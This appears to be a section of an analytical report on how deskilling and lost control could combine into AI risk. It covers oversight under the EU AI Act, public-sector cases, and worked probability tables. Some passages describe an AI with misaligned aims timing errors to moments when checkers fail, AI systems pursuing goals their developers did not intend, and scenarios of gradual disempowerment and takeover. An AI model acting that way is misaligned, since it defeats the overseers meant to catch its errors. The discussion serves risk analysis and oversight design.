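*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may have learned to ignore small steps and watch for signs of real trouble. This gives some support to the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts. The data do not settle this disagreement because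 they measure how often people interrupt, not whether they do so at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing users with planted errors. A ministry could test an AI auditor the same way, and airports already do something similar with baggage screeners. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling users afterwards which errors were planted might avoid that problem.

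### Leaving some work for people

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn that AI agents may take over routine work and leave people to handle the difficult cases and serious failures. People would still be accountable for the results but would no longer get the everyday experience that taught them how to deal with such cases. They would be "able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome". The researchers expect this to happen because people lose skills or, in the case of junior staff, never gain them (never-skilling), since junior staff often train on the simple tasks that agents are likely to take first.

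Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system that allocates work should occasionally give people tasks an AI agent could do more efficiently. It would also track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond that. An agent might help at first, then gradually withdraw.

Suppose a grid company has 1,000 routine jobs a month and assigns 5% of them to its ten engineers to keep them in practice. Each engineer does five jobs, which at three hours a job gives fifteen hours of practice a month. The company pays for 150 hours of work that it could have had for almost nothing. That may be a small price for maintaining the engineers' skills, but a rival without the scheme could charge less. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same pressure on safety checks, which agents competing on price may skip, and conclude that some checks need to be compulsory. Their argument seems to apply equally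 well to practice.

They propose the scheme without testing it. The scheme would probably help the engineers stay familiar with the grid, but routine jobs are poor practice for rare emergencies, so the company would still need Bainbridge's simulator.

### Governments that bought in their expertise

Consultants, like machines, can take over the work from which people learn. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments weaken themselves by relying on consulting firms, because organisations learn by doing. A department that pays consultants to design a new service learns little about designing services, so it has to hire consultants again next time and becomes worse at judging their work. Lord Agnew, then a British minister, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its brightest people of challenging work.

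This is a plausible way for a department to lose skill, but weakness could also lead to hiring consultants, since a department that already lacks skill has more reason to use them. Hiring them need not do lasting harm. Mazzucato and Collington themselves recommend contracts that require the department to learn from the work.

An inquiry in Australia shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. In 2007, the state of Queensland hired IBM to replace several computer systems, including the payroll for its public hospitals. The new payroll went live in March 2010, and thousands of staff received the wrong pay or none. The original price for the payroll was about A$6 million. By the time the Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry reported in 2013, the state expected to spend A$1.2 billion over eight years on fixing and running it.

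The state had kept the right to reject the system, and it had relied on outside contractors even to help choose IBM. The inquiry mainly blamed unwarranted urgency and a lack of diligence. Officials had not properly worked out what the payroll needed to do, and they failed to hold IBM to account. Better expertise might have made them more cautious, but the inquiry did not show that they had once had it and lost it.

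Queensland also gave up some of its formal control in 2010, when it signed a settlement that released IBM from legal claims over the project. The state later sued IBM and lost.

The British government had more success in recovering expertise. For years, its departments had bought most of their computing from a few large suppliers. In 2011 it set up the Government Digital Service, which hired its own developers and designers and built a single website, GOV.UK, which replaced the government's two main sites in 2012. The service also reviewed other departments' plans for spending on technology, and the government could block plans that failed the review. Having staff who had built a website made it much harder for suppliers to mislead the government about what one should cost.

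In-house experts make mistakes too. The same service built Verify, a system that let people prove their identity online. The service aimed for 25 million users by 2020, but the National Audit Office reported in 2019 that Verify had 3.6 million. Still, the British example shows that a government can rebuild a lost skill within a few years, at least when it can hire people who already have it.

### What European law asks of an overseer

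The European Union has tried to write the conditions for useful oversight into law through its AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use. These include some of the systems used in hiring, education, migration and essential services. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the article, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse what it does.

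Article 14 mainly covers how companies design these systems. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use them, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, Article 14 normally requires at least two such people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

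These rules deal fairly directly with lost skill and lack of information, since they require a competent overseer and outputs that a person can interpret. The rules are vaguer about time. "Necessary support" could include enough time to think, but Article 26 sets no minimum, so the official with sixty cases a day would have to rely on a generous reading of that phrase. The article also doesn't require deployers to check periodically whether overseers can still do the work without the system. A radiologist might be fully competent when the hospital assigns her to oversee an AI tool, but much less so after five years of agreeing with it.

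How much competence an overseer needs also depends on what they have to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. Casner's pilots had trouble even with taking over. Gaube and colleagues also suggest dividing oversight between people who correct single decisions as they happen and others who look for patterns over days or weeks. This would help with the shortage of time, because the second group could study the results without having to decide the next case.

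Nobody knows how well the duties will work, because they do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain products that EU safety law already covers. A more general duty on AI literacy has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

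### When there is nobody outside to ask

All the failures described here came to light because somebody else still had the missing knowledge. Casner and colleagues knew the right heading and could count the pilots who missed it. The Queensland inquiry could question people who understood payroll systems. Britain could hire web developers because thousands of them already worked elsewhere. These cases show that a right to decide can lose much of its value long before a society runs out of people who could advise on using it. They are much weaker evidence about a society with no such people left, because none of them took place in one.

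Such a society would presumably find it harder to recover, since it would have nobody to hire. It would also find it harder to discover its mistakes. People hear about a failed payroll because the staff don't get paid, but a grid that is slowly becoming less safe may show no signs that a layperson would recognise. The known cases are the ones somebody detected, so we can't infer from them how many others went unnoticed.

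The cases could also make the danger look greater than it is. A department may let its experts go because it can hire others. If it could not, it would have a much stronger reason to keep its own, just as governments with nuclear weapons try to keep people who can design them.

That reason only works if someone keeps count of the countries that still have experts. Suppose ten countries each have thirty engineers who can check an AI system that runs a power grid. The first country disbands its team, knowing it can borrow engineers from the other nine. Nothing goes wrong, so the second country does the same, and then the third. Even the ninth can still call on thirty engineers abroad. By the time the tenth considers disbanding its team, nine countries have managed without one, but each of them could borrow engineers from another country, and the tenth could not.

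## Which combinations of losses the risk arguments need

A society can lose competence and control separately. A country may still get the electricity it wants after disbanding its last team of grid engineers, or it may have excellent engineers but no say over its grid. We can sort such cases by asking whether a society has kept its collective competence, whether it has kept effective control, and whether progress continues. The eight possible combinations of answers apply to humanity as a whole as well as to the invented country in the table.

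| Collective competence | Effective control | Progress | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Continues | Engineers understand the grid, the ministry directs it, and it gets better every decade. |
| Kept | Kept | Stops | Voters decide that the grid is good enough and stop paying for research. |
| Kept | Lost | Continues | Able engineers write plans that change nothing, while an AI system keeps improving the grid. |
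| Kept | Lost | Stops | Able engineers want to modernise the grid, but AI systems enforce an old ban that nobody can repeal. |
| Lost | Kept (contested) | Continues | Nobody understands the grid, but an AI system runs it as voters ask and keeps improving it. |
| Lost | Kept (contested) | Stops | Nobody understands the grid, but voters ask the AI system to leave it as it is, and it does. |
| Lost | Lost | Continues | Nobody understands the grid or can change its priorities, but AI systems keep improving it. |
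| Lost | Lost | Stops | As in Forster's story, people complain to a committee while machinery that nobody understands wears out. |

The cases marked as contested depend on whether people can still judge the AI system's work. If they can't, they get what they ask for only as long as the system happens to follow their wishes. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is control or luck.

Yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree. A country might keep most of its control over hospitals and very little over its army.

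### What each argument assumes

Each risk argument depends on some of these losses and on further premises. In the table, "either" means the argument works whether or not people have suffered that loss.

| Argument | Competence | Power or control | Progress | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismanaged hazardous technology | Lost | People can still do great damage | Either | Nothing else prevents their mistakes |
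| System breakdown | Lost | Either | Either | People depend on a system, it fails, and no substitute is ready in time |
| Failed oversight | Lost, at least the skill of judging AI | Lost as a result | Either | The AI system's aims differ from people's |
| Gradual disempowerment | Either | Lost | Either | Institutions drift away from human interests |
| Stagnation | Either | Either | Stops | Hazards continue during the halt |
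| Lost autonomy | Either | Lost | Either | The benefits of AI do not make up for the loss |
| Lost care | Lost, in the form of the capacity to care | Either | Either | A life without caring is a bad one |

### Arguments that need lost competence

Critch and Krueger worry that weakened people will mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit. The least secure premise is that people would lose so much competence and still be in charge of such technologies. This requires a society that hands farming, medicine and law to machines but keeps its missiles or virus laboratories in human hands. That could happen if governments insist on human control of weapons because they are so dangerous, even as the schools and careers that produced competent officers decline. But the more thoroughly people delegate, the less likely an incompetent person is to be left in charge of anything dangerous.

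Critch and Krueger also describe how an AI system could become a threat to humanity without changing. Humanity might become less able to control the system or survive its effects, for example because a war had destroyed resources. Enfeeblement could have the same result. Suppose an AI system takes water from a river every summer to cool its computers. Farmers who can dig wells manage without the river, but their grandchildren, who never learned how, lose the harvest. This version of the argument doesn't require the weakened people to be in charge of anything dangerous.

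The argument from system breakdown does not require hostile or misaligned AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" unrelated to misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might still happen after researchers had solved alignment, because they are hard to rule out in advance. They expect society to enter this state as economic and strategic pressure leads it to give AI systems more access to critical work.

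A malfunction becomes a catastrophe only if people cannot repair or replace the system before their reserves run out. This is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Suppose an AI system that distributes a country's food fails, and the country has enough stocks for 90 days. If an older program can take over in a week, the country will struggle only briefly, but if people need two years to relearn how to distribute food themselves, many could starve.

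The failure also has to be widespread, or else other countries could send food. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways this could happen. Several systems might share a weakness and fail under the same conditions, or one system's failure might cause others to fail. Evidence that systems tend to fail together does not show that one failure would cause the others.

Retraining people after a breakdown may come too late. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows this with a calculation. Suppose an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the minimum skill it needs, the organisation must start with about 37% more than that minimum.

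The argument that oversight will fail depends on two premises, that people have lost the skill of judging AI and that the AI's aims differ from theirs. Both are needed because people without the skill can still rely on an AI system that shares their aims, at least while it works, and people with the skill have some chance of catching one that doesn't. Some evidence supports the second premise. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems acted as if they were pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

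Good automated checking may speed up the loss of judging skill. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. When the checker is very good, human skill adds little while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
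|---|---|---|
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

In this hypothetical example, the organisation with the best checker does no routine practice. It finds most errors while the checker works, but misses almost four in five once the checker fails. It starts rebuilding its skills at once, and within ten periods it is only 6 percentage points behind the other organisation. If it accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it finds 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails. Gan and Gan note that errors could be timed to such interruptions, which would be a particular danger with an AI system that had aims of its own.

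It is harder to show that lost skill would change the outcome, because people who had kept all their skill might still be unable to judge a far more capable system. Lost skill matters most when a practised person would notice what the AI system was doing and an unpractised person would miss it.

### Losing leverage without losing skill

Gradual disempowerment requires that people lose power and that institutions drift away from human interests, but it doesn't require anyone to lose a skill. Similarly, horses had not become worse at pulling when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but Mohseni mentions that the number of horses and mules in the United States then fell by more than half.

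Mohseni uses a model of bargaining to work out when people would stay as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them resources only if it needs something they supply or if they can make it costly to refuse. Let *d* be the share of the AI's output that depends on people, *c* the share they could destroy if bargaining failed, and *x* the share of all resources they need to be as well off as before. An AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them that well off only if

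$$x < d + c$$

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. If 30% of the AI's output depends on people, an agreement that leaves them at least that well off is possible, but not if only 4% depends on them and they could destroy another 2%. Human skill matters here only if it gives people something to supply or a way to cause the AI losses.

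Even if a good agreement is possible, people may not get it. An AI with enough bargaining power could offer them just enough to keep them working, which might leave them worse off than before. A peaceful agreement therefore does not prove that people have gained from AI.

The most contestable assumption in the argument for gradual disempowerment is that once people lose their leverage, nothing else would keep institutions serving their interests. Jedlička expects people to resist, and others hope that law or ownership would protect them. Mohseni replies that a law that still binds AI after people have lost their leverage needs an enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is a constraint built into the AI, it is a form of alignment. If some people control the AI, everyone else's safety depends on how much those people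 care about them.

This reply makes it harder to rely on law alone, but an AI that cared enough about people could still keep them well off after they had lost all leverage. Mohseni argues that the amount of care required approaches perfect alignment as AI becomes more capable, but this assumes the AI's appetite for resources is unlimited. An AI with limited goals might leave people alone. They could still be disempowered, though, since the main model measures how well off people are, not how much they decide.

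Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. If companies and governments drift away from what people want, obedient AI systems could help them drift faster.

### A halt in progress, and losses that are bad in themselves

The stagnation argument works even if people are competent and in control. MacAskill's version requires progress to level off while serious hazards continue. The weakest premise is that progress will level off, given AI's recent research results, though a government could still use AI to enforce a worldwide ban on research. Most people would probably lose control over their future under such a government, so this form of stagnation would also involve disempowerment.

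Bostrom's version needs a permanent halt and the judgment that humanity's unrealised potential would be a terrible loss. It does not need continuing hazards. Critch and Krueger leave permanent stagnation out of their report on existential safety, partly to avoid a debate about which futures fall too far short of that potential. They also think most readers would not naturally call it an existential risk.

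The arguments from lost autonomy and lost care need a value judgment, but they don't need to predict a disaster. Krook predicts that institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones. The weakest premise in Krook's argument is that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, which invites counterexamples such as a small loss of autonomy that cures a painful disease. To show that people should refuse to trade autonomy for what AI offers, it would be enough to argue that those particular benefits are worth less than autonomy.

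Rousse relies on a value judgment that is easier to accept, since few people would want a life in which nothing mattered to them. But caring does not make people good. Rousse points out that drug cartels care about their operations, so the argument rests on the claim that caring makes a life worth living, whatever the person cares about.

The factual premise is less secure. Rousse thinks that people will care less if AI systems settle every uncertainty for them. Margondai and colleagues expect the skill of checking an AI system's work to fade without practice, but they see no obvious reason why handing over tasks would erode the ability to know what one wants and what would count as success. A programmer who no longer writes code may be worse at finding bugs but still know what she wants the program to do. Rousse would worry more about a programmer who also let an AI system choose her projects.

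None of these arguments works if individual deskilling is the only loss. Suppose nine in ten of the world's programmers can no longer write code without AI. The remaining tenth could teach others and inspect and repair code, so collective competence may survive. The programmers could keep their votes, savings and trade unions. Software might improve faster than ever, and people who cannot write code can still run their own lives and care about their children. The loss becomes dangerous only when combined with something else, such as a shortage of teachers, dependence on a system that fails, or AI whose aims differ from people's.

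### Why permanence needs its own argument

Any of the losses in the eight cases could be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Showing that a loss is permanent therefore takes separate evidence that people couldn't recover from it. The citizens of many dictatorships, for example, lost nearly all their political power and later regained it.

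The fact that a loss of power has lasted a long time does not prove that it is permanent either. If people had been powerless for 200 years, we would know only that they had not recovered yet. To show that they never would, we would have to explain what rules out recovery.

It is easier to explain why lost power would be permanent than why lost competence would be. People developed their present skills without AI, so they could presumably do so again given enough time, resources and freedom. Similarly, MacAskill expects that some culture would eventually restart progress after a long halt. But those who gain power can use it to stop others from taking it back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people, and that societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run by machines might not have this limit. Lost competence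 might therefore become permanent mainly because people had also lost the power to rebuild it.

People who expect the same events can give very different probabilities for "loss of control" if they disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* implies that there is no clear way back. Stix and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by rating events separately for severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop).

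Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. Because people might lose their influence without any sudden disaster, the calculation needs another term:

$$P(\text{permanent loss}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{permanent loss} \mid \text{catastrophe}) + P(\text{permanent loss without catastrophe})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that one catastrophe in ten would cause a permanent loss, and that there is a 2% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent loss is 1% plus 2%, or 3%.

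Now suppose that new safety measures reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 4%, mainly by preventing the milder ones. One in five of the remaining catastrophes would cause a permanent loss, so they contribute 0.8% and the total risk of permanent loss falls to 2.8%. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe is therefore misleading on its own, because it falls here even though the world becomes slightly safer. The measures don't reduce the risk from gradual disempowerment, which now makes up most of the total.

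### Counting the same future twice

Overlapping losses make it easy to overstate the total risk. Suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity loses its collective competence. The chance of disempowerment is 50% if that happens and 20% if it does not. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. Out of 100 possible futures, we would expect:

| | Disempowerment | No disempowerment | Total |
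|---|---|---|---|
| Competence lost | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Competence kept | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The chance of disempowerment is therefore 32%. Adding this to the 40% chance of lost competence gives 72%, but that double-counts the 20 futures with both losses, so the chance of at least one loss is 52%.

The figure of 72 is the total number of losses across the 100 futures, 20 of which contain two. Sienicki and Sienicki note that we can add expected harms even if the events are linked, as long as we count no harm twice. If lost competence and disempowerment each did a separate £10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be £4 trillion plus £3.2 trillion, or £7.2 trillion. But we cannot add the probabilities to find the chance that at least one of the losses occurs.

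We also cannot tell from the table what would happen if we prevented one of the losses. If lost competence causes the extra disempowerment, preserving competence would reduce the chance of disempowerment from 32% to 20%. But rapid automation might cause both losses separately, in which case training people would preserve their competence but leave the chance of disempowerment at 32%.

Disempowerment could also cause lost competence, because people who lose their jobs and influence have less reason to keep learning. If so, preventing disempowerment would reduce the chance of lost competence from 40% to about 29%, but training would not protect people's power. The same 100 futures are compatible with all these explanations. Even if lost competence causes disempowerment, training would still leave a 20% chance of disempowerment, most of the original risk.

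### Are the losses too entangled to separate?

Some writers describe the losses as a single causal chain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, so they bypass people and hand more decisions to AI. People's abilities then atrophy until they can no longer challenge those decisions. They can still vote, but their disempowerment has become irreversible. If the losses always lead to one another in this way, most of the eight cases would be brief stages on the way to the same outcome, and separating them would seem pointless.

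Separating them is still useful because they have different remedies. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026), a formal study of rules and actions, gives an example. A trader who has already sold her goods may still have the legal power to sell them but has nothing to hand over, so she needs new stock. A trader who goes bankrupt before selling still has the goods but has lost the legal power to sell them, so she needs that power back.

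Training preserves skill, and some jobs require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require licensed reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

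These rules help keep operators and pilots competent, but don't give them a say in whether the plant stays open or where the airline flies. A pensioner who owns shares in the power company has a small say in how it is run, even if she knows nothing about reactors. The European Union's AI Act reflects this difference by requiring overseers to have authority as well as competence and training.

A remedy for one loss can make the other worse. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can each supply what an AI needs, competition reduces each group's share to what it would get without an agreement. Training more engineers would make a country more competent, but it could leave each engineer with less bargaining power unless they negotiated together.

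Some links also don't depend on anyone becoming less skilled. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. More of the economy could then drift away from what people want.

The objection is still partly right, because a country that protected only competence or only control might eventually lose both. Where control depends on someone being able to judge an AI system, training inspectors helps to preserve both. Power can also protect competence, as when a trade union wins a contract that guarantees apprenticeships.

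But anyone who wants to interrupt a series of losses has to know which step to prevent. The step from losing abilities to being unable to challenge decisions looks particularly weak, because people can strike, protest or vote out a government without understanding the technology they object to. If so, protecting their rights to do these things could prevent disempowerment even in a society that had already lost much of its expertise.

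The remedies also have different deadlines. A country has to train new experts before the last people who can teach them are gone. Mohseni recommends that people preserve their power by securing binding commitments while they can still halt the development of more capable AI, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. A country could meet one deadline and miss the other, for example if it had excellent inspectors in 2060 but no power to act on their findings.
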